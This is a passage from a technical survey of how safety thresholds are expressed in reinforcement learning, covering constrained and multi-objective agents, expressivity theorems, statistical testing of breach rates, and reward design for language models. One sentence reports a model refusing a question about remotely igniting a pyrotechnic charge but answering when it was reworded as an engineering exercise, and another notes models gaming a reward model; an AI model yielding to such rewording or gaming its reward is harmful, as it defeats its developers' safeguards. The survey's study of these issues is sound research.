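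The more flexible agents did worse at every size, and the gap widened as the networks grew. Larger networks also made some agents worse on their own training family. For agents that aimed at a target combination of items, average utility fell from 17.4 with the small network to 0.5 with the large one. Malerba and Mannion think this happened because training was noisier and agents got stuck in poor policies, and that better training settings might solve it.

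Agents also pursued outcomes that suited a different utility function from the one they were given. In one fixed layout, Malerba and Mannion collected the outcomes that no other known outcome beat. Some agents had been trained with utility functions that reward items only up to a certain number. When these agents reached one of the collected outcomes, it was the right one for the function they were given only 33% to 45% of the time. For agents trained with linear functions, the figure was 35% to 67%. An agent can therefore be capable of every behaviour a user might want and still choose the wrong one when the user changes the utility function.

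Adding the accumulated rewards to the input raised the utility of threshold agents with tiny networks from 4.9 to 9.0 but had mixed effects elsewhere. Larger networks could perhaps infer what they had collected from the items missing from the grid, but most real damage can't be counted by looking at the environment.

### Policies conditioned on a cost limit

Research on constrained problems also uses this idea. The agent receives a limit on average harm (usually called cost in this literature) as an input, much as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent receives the multiplier. The hard part is keeping average harm within limits the agent has never trained on.

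Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at thirteen limits from 10 to 70. Their method, CCPO, splits each value estimate into two parts,

$$Q(s,a\mid\epsilon)=\psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon),$$

where $\psi$ describes the state and action, and $z$ depends only on the limit $\epsilon$. What the agent learns about the robot at one limit then carries over to the others. For each limit, CCPO calculates which action probabilities would earn the most while respecting it, and trains the policy to imitate them.

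One alternative was to add the limit to the state and train a standard constrained algorithm. Another was to train a policy for each of the three limits and interpolate between the nearest two. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit for one version of each alternative.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the state | Interpolated policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, driving in a circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
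| Car, driving in a circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, flying in a circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, speed task | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Ant, speed task | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

Giving the network the limit was not enough, because three training limits were too few examples for it to learn what the number meant. Interpolation was also unreliable, perhaps because the average of two sensible actions need not be sensible. For example, if one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their actions leads straight into it.

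Yao and colleagues claim that CCPO uses training limits at least twice as efficiently as interpolation, because it did better with three limits than interpolation did with six. The average excess was 0.7 for CCPO and 12.5 for interpolation. These averages leave out the ant, the one task where interpolation was safer, and more than half of interpolation's excess comes from the drone's speed task. The claim is also about the number of training limits, not computing time, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that CCPO needs more computation than methods that adjust a multiplier.

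### Learning from records alone

Many recent methods learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, so the agent does no damage while it learns. A popular approach trains a network to predict the next action from the recent past, the return still to earn and the cost still to incur. A user can then ask for a return of 12 and a cost of 4, for example, and the network imitates the recorded runs with those totals.

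*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this. First, training teaches the network to match both the requested return and the requested cost, although the user wants to maximise the return and only cap the cost. Second, the records may contain few runs with the requested combination. Users ask for high return with low cost, which is often the rarest combination. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs has the requested combination, the bound on the gap between request and result is proportional to $1/\alpha+2$, and it also grows with the square of the run's length. The factor $1/\alpha+2$ is 12 if the combination appears in 10% of the runs and 102 if it appears in 1%.

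In the running example, records of only Rough and Gamble would contain many runs with a return of 12 and no damage. A network that imitates those runs would play Gamble and reproduce its accidents, because the successful runs don't show the risk the agent took.

Bai and colleagues add an adjustable penalty on cost and give more weight to recorded runs that combine high return with low cost. They report better results than earlier methods across several limits. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the roles of the limit and the reward differently, by generating whole plans. The limit determines which plans the method should generate, and the reward only ranks those plans. The method met the cost limit on 36 of 38 tasks, and on 21 it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

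The user can also adjust the limit without a conditioned policy. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) switches between several trained policies to meet whatever limit the user sets. This method behaved safely on more of the tasks than the methods it was compared with.

Quality varies a great deal from task to task. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares methods using costs scaled so that the limit is 1. On four navigation tasks, one of the networks that imitate a requested return and cost had average costs of 1.68, 1.57, 0.69 and 1.05. Policy switching stayed within the limit on average on all four, with average costs between 0.58 and 0.96. But the standard deviation on the task with the 0.96 average was 2.35, so a user who sets the limit to 1 may still get costs far above it.

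Strict settings seem to be the hardest. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents at a range of cost budgets. These agents adapt to a new task during use, without changes to the network. The proposed method had the highest return in four of five environments and mostly stayed within budget, with violations concentrated at budgets near zero. An earlier method was so cautious that it left much of its budget unused. Another often far exceeded the limit, with an average cost of about 6 at a budget of 1. Testing only one generous budget would have missed these differences.

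### Is it the transform that helps?

Vamplew and colleagues are right about rewards if the environment gives the agent only the computed reward and not the amount of damage. A reward of −30 could result from a run with damage of 5 or 500, so the program can't calculate what the reward would have been under a limit of 10.

But a designer can write the limit into the reward and still keep the measurements. The reward for a step is $x_t-K$ if the total crosses the limit $L$ in that step, and $x_t$ otherwise. If the program has stored $x_t$ and $d_t$, it can recalculate this reward for every value of $L$, as in the table of payments above. As shown earlier, this reward and the utility transform give every policy the same score apart from a constant. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent already learns from a reward with an adjustable parameter, the multiplier.

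In the mine cart experiments, keeping the objectives separate inside the network seems to account for most of the improvement. Abels and colleagues also tested a network that received the weights, calculated a single reward from the stored measurements and estimated a single value. It could in principle learn for many weights, but with constant price changes its regret was 0.435, worse than ignoring the weights. A version that trained on the same kind of randomly chosen weights but estimated each objective separately had a regret of 0.278, and adding the current weights to its training reduced this to 0.222.

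This is stronger evidence for separating measurement from judgement than for putting the utility function in any particular place. It also may not apply fully to thresholds, because separate averages can mislead an agent whose utility has a threshold. An agent with adjustable thresholds has to learn from rewards, as Malerba and Mannion's did, or estimate the whole distribution of totals.

Vamplew and colleagues still have a practical point. Engineers who put a limit into a reward function usually return a single number and discard the measurements behind it. If the utility function is separate, they have to record those measurements, and the user can adjust the limit.

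### Choosing from the set

A long list of policies can be hard to use, so it can help to make a shortlist that contains, for every setting, a policy that scores close to the best. In the running example, Rough and Gamble form such a shortlist. For limits from 4 to just under 15, Gamble scores 9 and Careful scores 10, so dropping Careful lowers the best available score by at most one point. But it also removes the only policy that never breaks these limits. Anyone who shortens the list by utility alone should therefore check how the worst runs change.

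The comparison also depends on the measure. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the share of runs that exceed the budget and the average excess. At a limit of 14, Rough exceeds the limit by 1 unit in every run. Gamble exceeds it in 10% of runs, but its excess averaged over all runs is 1.6 units. Rough looks worse by the first measure and better by the second, so a user who sees only one of them could pick the wrong policy.

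A user who can see the policies still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lets users specify a safety budget at the time of use, cautions that choosing the budget may require domain knowledge or calibration. The managers of a mine may know roughly what a broken contract would cost them, but a patient choosing between two dose limits will probably need a doctor to explain what each would mean.

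## Checking what each form can express and guarantee

A threshold can fail because the chosen form cannot describe the behaviour the designer wants, however well training goes. It can also fail when the form is right but the trained agent still exceeds the limit.

### The reward hypothesis

If the reward hypothesis holds for safety limits, a separate utility function is only a convenience, because some reward function could always replace it.

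*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) defends a broad version of this idea. It proposes that an agent maximising one reward in a rich environment would develop abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence along the way. Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) summarises the reply as a warning that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the reply as based on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, and as concerned with which kind of reward is the better foundation for general intelligence.

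The two sides are partly answering different questions. An agent might become very capable by maximising a single number, even if no such number can express a limit like "at most 4 units of damage on average". A designer who has to enforce such a limit needs to know whether a single number can express it, and there are theorems on that question.

### What a reward without memory can express

In a weak sense, a reward expresses a limit if it makes the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that such a reward always exists for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. But the designer would already have to know the policy, so there would be nothing left to learn.

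They therefore require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the designer does. Training on a complex task rarely produces an optimal policy, so the reward should also favour the better policies among the imperfect ones.

The paper's first theorem covers rankings that depend only on expected totals, such as mean task return and mean damage. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking amounts to ordering by a weighted sum of the totals, such as $\mathbb{E}[X] - w\,\mathbb{E}[D]$.

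The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, as in the proof that constrained problems have no duality gap. Any reward of this kind scores a policy by a weighted sum of these frequencies. If the ranking depends only on mean return and mean damage, two policies with the same means must get the same score. The frequencies that policies can produce fill a region with room to move in every direction the environment allows. Moving in a direction that leaves both means unchanged therefore can't change the score, so the score must be a linear function of the two means.

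We can see the obstacle in the running example. Suppose the agent plays Rough in a share $q$ of its runs and Gamble in the rest. The weighted score is

$$(12+2q) - w\,(3+12q) = (12-3w) + (2-12w)\,q,$$

which is a straight line in $q$. With a limit of 4 on mean damage, the designer's ranking improves until $q = 1/12$ and gets worse after that. No straight line has a peak in the middle.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several rankings, including lexicographic orders and the rule "maximise one total once another has reached its threshold". A single reward can't express any of them, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets or none can. The theorem doesn't rule out a step-level threshold, because a penalty for more than 4 units of damage in one step is a reward that depends only on that step.

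Their second theorem concerns the return, which is the total reward from a single run. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility function that flattens out as the return grows would describe this caution. Skalse and Abate show that no second reward function can have that utility as its return if runs never end and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under these conditions, if two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is always a straight-line function of the other.

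The same applies to a penalty of 1 for each unit of damage up to 4 and 6 for each unit beyond. This penalty ranks runs in the same order as a plain count of damage. But it must penalize the fifth unit more than the fourth, and a reward without memory can't do that because it can't depend on how much damage came before.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception where only one history can lead to each state. The state then determines the total, so the reward can follow any function of it. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not work in a different one. The running total described earlier largely avoids both problems, since a program that can measure damage can add the total to the state.

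Adding memory to the state does not let a fixed reward express a threshold on the average. The first theorem holds for any set of states, including states that include a running total, so no fixed reward can reproduce the designer's ranking when the threshold is on the average. This is one reason methods for constrained problems keep changing the multiplier during training.

Some safety requirements concern what could happen rather than what does happen. For example, an agent that pushes a box into a corner can't move it back, so a designer might require that the agent can always return to its starting state. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal. They prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal requirement in any particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on the environment. The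 designer would have to list, for each environment, the states from which the agent can't return.

### SER and ESR under the same test

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. This gives only a partial order, because reward machines (rewards that depend on a small memory device), long-run average rewards and a logic for statements about time can each express a task that the others cannot.

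Under this definition, SER can express every ESR objective if the designer may use any number of objectives and any utility function. The designer can add an objective for each state-action pair that counts how often the agent takes that action in that state. The expected counts determine the policy in every state it reaches, and so the probability of every possible run. A utility function of the expected counts can therefore reproduce any average over runs, and every ESR objective is such an average.

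Some objectives can be expressed under SER but not under ESR. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between left and right, and the designer wants it to choose each half of the time. Under SER, a utility function can peak where the probability of choosing left is one half. Under ESR, the score is an average of the scores for left and right, so an even mixture can never score higher than both.

SER is more expressive here only because its utility function is allowed to be extremely complicated. With just two objectives, task return and damage, only ESR can distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one with the same means, and only SER can rank the mixture of Rough and Gamble above either policy alone.

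Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, and they advise designers to know several and choose among them based on the task. Their comparison also leaves out policies with memory, which a run-level limit generally needs. So SER's higher expressiveness ranking is not a good reason to pick it over ESR.

### Safety as an absolute priority

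Shakerinava and colleagues start from the designer's preferences and work out what kind of reward those preferences require. In classical utility theory, an agent has preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If these preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number.

Continuity is the axiom that matters for safety. It requires that if you prefer $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. For one catastrophic outcome, Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a chance of the catastrophe, however small, is worse than every lottery without it.

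The two axioms conflict. If one safe lottery is better than another, adding even a tiny chance of catastrophe to the better one makes it the worse of the two. The preference reverses abruptly, and no probability of catastrophe makes the two lotteries equally good.

The utility then needs two numbers. A safe outcome has the value $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe has the value $(-1, 0)$. When we average over outcomes, the first number becomes the probability of safety minus 1. The agent compares policies by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. If "more than 4 units of damage in a run" counts as the catastrophe, the agent chooses Careful, which is safe with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for Gamble and 0 for Rough.

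In earlier examples, constrained problems sometimes required random choices, and the best action in one state could depend on how often runs started in another. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that neither problem arises for lexicographic preferences in finite tasks, where there is always a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every starting state.

They explain the contrast with a further axiom, independence. If you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not change that preference. Lexicographic preferences obey this axiom, but preferences based on a limit on an average do not. With a limit of 4 on mean damage, the designer prefers Gamble to Rough. Suppose bad weather cancels 80% of all runs, and cancelled runs earn nothing and do no damage. Rough's mean damage falls from 15 to 3, which meets the limit, and its mean return of 2.8 beats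 Gamble's 2.4. The designer now prefers Rough, although the weather affects both policies equally.

The proof requires a discount factor below 1 on both numbers, but the safety number in the two-part utility has a factor of exactly 1, so the published theorem doesn't quite cover the case that motivates it. The conclusion probably still holds. For runs of limited length, we can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step, provided the agent knows how many steps remain.

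Shakerinava and colleagues concede that cases where no trade-off is acceptable may be less common in practice. They also note that a simpler, single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The penalty bounds discussed earlier are examples.

### Utility functions without a best policy

A designer may also write down a utility function that no policy maximises. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example under the SER criterion. The agent makes one choice, between a reward of $(1,0)$ and a reward of $(0,1)$. If it chooses the former with probability $p$, its expected return is $(p, 1-p)$. The utility function is $1/|x-y|$, except that it is 0 when $x$ and $y$ are equal, so the policy scores

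$$\frac{1}{|2p-1|} \quad \text{for } p \neq \tfrac12, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } p = \tfrac12 .$$

A $p$ of 0.6 scores 5, 0.51 scores 50 and 0.501 scores 500. The agent can always score higher by moving $p$ closer to 0.5, but it scores nothing at exactly 0.5.

Thresholds can cause the same problem in a less artificial way. Suppose a designer requires mean damage to be "below 4" rather than "at most 4". In the running example, this limits the agent to playing Rough in less than one twelfth of its runs. Whatever share it picks, a slightly larger one is still allowed and earns more, so no share is best. Under "at most 4", the best share is exactly one twelfth.

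Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a best policy exists for each starting state if the utility function is continuous. A hard step is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it, although a best policy may still exist, as "at most 4" shows. A slope beyond the limit is continuous, so the theorem covers it.

Even then, the best policy can change during a run. In another of their examples, the agent first earns $(1,0)$ and then chooses between $(2,20)$ and $(3,1)$. The utility function is $\sqrt{x^2+1}+y/20$.

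| Judged from | Choosing $(2,20)$ | Choosing $(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the run | 4.16 | **4.17** |
| The moment of choice | **3.24** | 3.21 |

At the start, the agent plans to take $(3,1)$. When it reaches the choice, it prefers $(2,20)$ if it evaluates only what is still to come. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that this reversal cannot happen if the utility is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the objectives. A threshold on damage generally does not have this form, so the agent must keep judging its choices by the totals for the whole run.

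They also show that even when no utility function matches a ranking, as with a lexicographic order, a utility function can still have the same best policies. Their construction gives positive values to the best outcomes and 0 to everything else. This proves that such a function exists, but it would be a poor training signal, since an agent far from the best policy would receive only zeros and learn nothing from them.

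### Four claims about safety

When somebody describes a method as safe, they may be making any of four claims:

- The optimal policy is safe.
- The policy that training produced is safe.
- Every policy the agent tried while learning was safe.
- The finished policy has passed a test.

We may learn little about the trained policy from a proof about the optimal one. With the hard step at the run level and a deduction of 21, Careful scores 10 and Gamble scores 9.9, so the optimal policy never exceeds the limit. But a policy that scores within 1% of the best can still have an accident in one run in ten. With a deduction of 100, Gamble scores only 2, so a small training error is less likely to lead to Gamble. A designer who relies on a proof about the optimal policy should check how far below it the best unsafe policy scores.

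The table shows what supports the first three claims for each form. "Safe" refers to whatever the form limits, so a policy that counts as safe in the last row may still have runs far above the limit.

| Form | The optimal policy is safe if | The learned policy is safe if | Policies tried during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an event in a step | accidents are avoidable and the penalty is large enough | training gets close enough to the optimum | often unsafe, because the agent learns from accidents |
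| Deduction on a run's total | some policy meets the limit, the deduction is large enough and the agent has a memory | training gets close enough to the optimum | often unsafe |
| Safety threshold ranked first | some policy meets the threshold | training converges and value estimates are accurate | may be unsafe |
| Constraint on the average | some policy meets the limit | the designer doesn't stop at a moment when the policy exceeds it | safe with high probability, for some methods with a known safe policy |

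The convergence theorems mentioned earlier don't generally cover large neural networks, so for these networks the claim about the learned policy depends mostly on test results.

The claim about learning matters mainly when the agent learns in the real world rather than in a simulator.

### Staying within the limit while learning

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm for several objectives keeps expected harm within the limit throughout training. Earlier work had similar guarantees for a single objective.

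The main assumption is that the learner already knows one policy that stays strictly within every limit, and how much harm that policy does. For a car, this might be a conservative rule-based controller. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and runs of fixed length. The learner doesn't otherwise need to know the rewards, the harms or how the environment responds to its actions.

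For each run, the algorithm proposes a new policy. It is optimistic about rewards, which encourages exploration, and pessimistic about harm. Let $C$ be its cautious upper estimate of the new policy's expected harm, $\tau$ the limit and $\gamma$ the harm of the known policy. If $C$ is above $\tau$, the algorithm follows the known policy with probability

$$\psi = \frac{C-\tau}{C-\gamma}$$

and the new policy otherwise. The mixture's expected harm is then at most $\tau$, provided the estimate is right.

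Suppose the limit is 4, the known policy is Gamble with a mean of 3, and the new policy is Rough with an estimate of 15. The formula gives $\psi = 11/12$, the same mixture that solved the constrained problem earlier. Before the agent has any data, it has to assume that the new policy does the maximum possible damage. If a step can do up to 30 units of damage, a run of five steps can do up to 150, so the agent follows Gamble with probability 146/147, or 99.3%.

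The theorem limits only the expected harm, so "zero violation" guarantees little about single runs, as with any limit on an average. This mixture of Rough and Gamble therefore qualifies as safe. The version for single steps likewise limits only the expected harm in a step.

The known policy also affects how fast the agent learns. Li and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the gap to the best safe policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ episodes. The bound's main term contains the factor $1/(\tau-\gamma)^2$, where $\tau-\gamma$ is the known policy's safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples that term.

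If the learner knows a safe policy but not how much harm that policy does, it can run the policy until it has measured the harm well enough, and the guarantee of zero violation still holds. If it knows no safe policy, it has to look for one and will probably exceed the limit while searching. Li and colleagues prove that the total excess then stays below a constant, however long training continues.

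Another version explores without knowing how the user weighs the objectives, then computes a safe policy for any weighting without further runs. The user still has to set the limit before exploration starts, because the algorithm needs it to decide what is safe to explore.

The method also offers a way to solve the earlier problem of merging many policies from training into one. Li and colleagues average how often the policies take each action in each state, and derive a single policy from those averages. The published algorithm seems to use the true frequencies, which a learner in an unknown environment can only estimate. A practical version would need some extra margin for estimation error.

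### Testing the finished policy

Testing works for any form of threshold because it requires only the finished policy and a record of what the policy did. After training, the designer runs the policy many times and counts the runs that exceed the limit.

If the true breach rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%.

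| Breach rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without a breach |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Short tests are easy to pass by luck. Twenty runs of Gamble include no accident 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. In these cases Gamble appears to do no damage and looks better than Careful in every respect.

A strict test also rejects many good policies. A policy that breaches the limit in 0.5% of runs has half the breach rate that a 1% requirement allows, but it gets through 299 runs without a breach only 22% of the time. The designer can allow one breach by lengthening the test to 473 runs, for the same requirement and confidence, but has to fix that number before the test begins.

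Testing many policies also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose ten policies each have a breach rate of exactly 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A designer can easily run into this problem when choosing among policies from different training rounds, or from a set trained for different limits. Lowering the permitted error for each policy from 5% to 0.5% corrects for ten attempts, but raises the number of runs required for each from 299 to 528.

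Limits on an average are harder to test, because a rare accident can change the average a great deal. If damage in a run is always between 0 and 30, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true mean at 95% confidence by

$$\text{measured mean} + 30\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

Confirming that Gamble's mean of 3 is within a limit of 4 takes about 1,350 runs, enough to shrink this margin to about 1. Without an upper limit on the damage in a run, the inequality gives no bound.

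All of these figures depend on the test resembling later use. If a simulator makes the brakes slightly too strong, a million runs will not show how often the real car fails to stop. As a precaution, Skalse and Abate suggest training the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one, which leaves some room for errors in the simulation.

### Keeping the threshold in the test

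Philip Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva and colleagues made such a test part of the learning algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). (This Thomas is not the author of the penalty bound.) They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The user defines a measure $g$ of unwanted behaviour, where any value above 0 is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate $\delta$. For a limit of 4 on mean damage, $g$ would be the mean damage minus 4. The algorithm must then satisfy

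$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned policy}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The algorithm divides the available data into two parts. It uses one to find a policy that earns a high return and seems likely to pass a safety test. It uses the other to run the test, calculating an upper bound on $g$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

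The guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the policy. Training can use a penalty, a utility transform or a multiplier, and the neural network can be any size. If training goes badly, the test should reject the result. The threshold also stays in a form the user can read, and nobody has to convert it into a penalty.

The data can come from runs of an older policy, so the new one doesn't have to act before the test. The algorithm gives more weight to runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce than the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a five-step run, that run counts 32 times. In long runs, the weights can become so extreme that a few runs may dominate the estimate and make the upper bound too loose for any policy to pass.

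The guarantee no longer holds if the designer keeps adjusting the policy and testing it on the same data until it passes. The method also does nothing to prevent harm during data collection.

Also, $\delta$ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, but not what share of the returned policies are unsafe. Suppose that out of 1,000 training attempts, 900 produce a policy with a breach rate of 1%, which the user considers too high, and 100 produce one that never breaches. About 45 of the bad policies pass the 299-run test, along with all 100 good ones, so about 31% of the policies that pass are bad. If 900 attempts produced good policies and 100 produced bad ones, about 0.5% of the policies that pass would be bad.

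## Thresholds in the training of language models

Developers who use reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful and less harmful must also decide where to put a safety threshold. No sensor can measure the harm in a text, so another model has to estimate it. Every threshold in this section applies to such an estimate.

### Scoring a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a run is one complete answer. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model $r$ to predict these choices:

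$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A difference of 2.2 between two answers' scores means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 0 has no meaning of its own, and a designer who wants a threshold has to set a reference point for the scale.

In the last stage, the language model $\pi$ learns to maximise

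$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, explains that this term stabilises training and helps prevent answers that score well with the reward model but badly with people.

The KL term, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model $\pi_0$, also weakens penalties. For a fixed reward $r$ and a KL weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Deducting $K$ from an answer's reward therefore divides its odds relative to any other answer by $e^{K/\beta}$. With $K=1$, this factor is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ but only about 7 for $\beta=0.5$. The trained model can therefore still give an unsafe answer that the starting model often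 gave, despite a finite penalty.

The reward model usually gives its score once, at the final token. All earlier rewards are zero (apart from the KL term), so the return of an answer is its last reward. Transforming the reward is then the same as transforming the return, so RSR and ESR coincide. However, the program must apply the transform only at the final token, because some transforms turn zero into a negative number, and a model that received this number for every token would learn to write short answers. A limit on the average over many answers is still a different requirement.

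### Four ways to combine helpfulness and safety

Llama 2 had separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$, with scores between 0 and 1. It switched between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{for prompts tagged as risky, or if } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This resembles a threshold that puts safety first, but it doesn't always rank safer answers higher. On an ordinary prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10. On a risky prompt, helpfulness doesn't count.

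Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, anchor each score to a reference answer for the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, it is a score that only about 15% of the starting model's own answers exceed. They then add up

$$u = \log\sigma(r_{\text{help}}-r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}) + \log\sigma(r_{\text{harmless}}-r_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{ref}}).$$

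Each term rises almost one for one with the score when the score is well below the reference and is nearly flat when the score is well above it, so the term is a smooth version of the slope beyond a limit. Each $\sigma$ is the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. If the two judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both counts, which makes it a form of logical "and".

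Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats both references with probability 0.9 to an answer that beats one with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.99. A sum of the raw scores rates these answers equally, because the second answer's high score offsets its low one. With the transform, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8 ($0.81/0.446$).

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, anchor the safety score with labels. Their crowdworkers rank pairs of answers by harmlessness and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The resulting cost model $C$ learns to give negative numbers to safe answers and positive numbers to unsafe ones. Ideally, every answer would have $C\le 0$. Dai and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they require only

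$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. A multiplier enforces the constraint, so at any moment the model trains on $R-\lambda C$.

OpenAI's method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, multiplies the scores:

$$r = h\cdot s .$$

Here $s$ scores compliance with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A refusal can earn a high $h$ if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives. OpenAI's earlier approach rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which worked badly when the user's intent was unclear. Its o3 model refused a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but answered in full when the same question was worded like an engineering exercise.

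### Two answers under each rule

Suppose one answer to a delicate question is detailed but slightly unsafe, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.4. Another is safe but dull, with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a safety of 0.95. We treat each score as the probability of beating a reference, and use the log-odds of helpfulness as $R$ and the log-odds of safety as $-C$, to put all four rules on the same scale. Real systems use different models for these scores, so the table compares only the formulas.

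| Rule | Helpful answer | Dull answer | The dull answer wins if the helpful one's safety is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ordinary prompt | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2, risky prompt | 0.40 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | **−1.02** | −1.26 | 0.32 |
| Safe RLHF, $\lambda=0.5$ | **1.99** | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Safe RLHF, $\lambda=2$ | 1.39 | **5.04** | 0.81 |
| Safe-completions product | **0.36** | 0.285 | 0.32 |

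Under Safe RLHF, the ranking of the two answers reverses at a multiplier of about 0.91, so it can change during training even though the answers stay the same. Llama 2's ranking depends mostly on whether someone tagged the prompt.

Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". Their reward multiplies helpfulness by a safety score $s$, so it is strict only at $s=0$, where the reward is zero however helpful the response is. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, more helpfulness can make up for less safety.

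The log-sigmoid sum and the product rank every pair of answers in this example in the same order, because $\log h+\log s=\log(hs)$. Their rankings can differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a detailed style of answering always has a helpfulness of 0.9, and a safety score of 1 in 70% of cases but 0.01 in the other 30%. Its average product is 0.63, more than twice that of the dull answer, but its average logarithm is −1.49, below the dull answer's −1.26. The product can't fall below zero, so it penalizes a severe violation no more than it penalizes a useless answer. The logarithm has no lower bound, which makes it the more cautious choice when nobody can predict how an answer will turn out.

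### Effects on harm, refusals and helpfulness

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human labellers marked 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons of helpfulness, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of the time.

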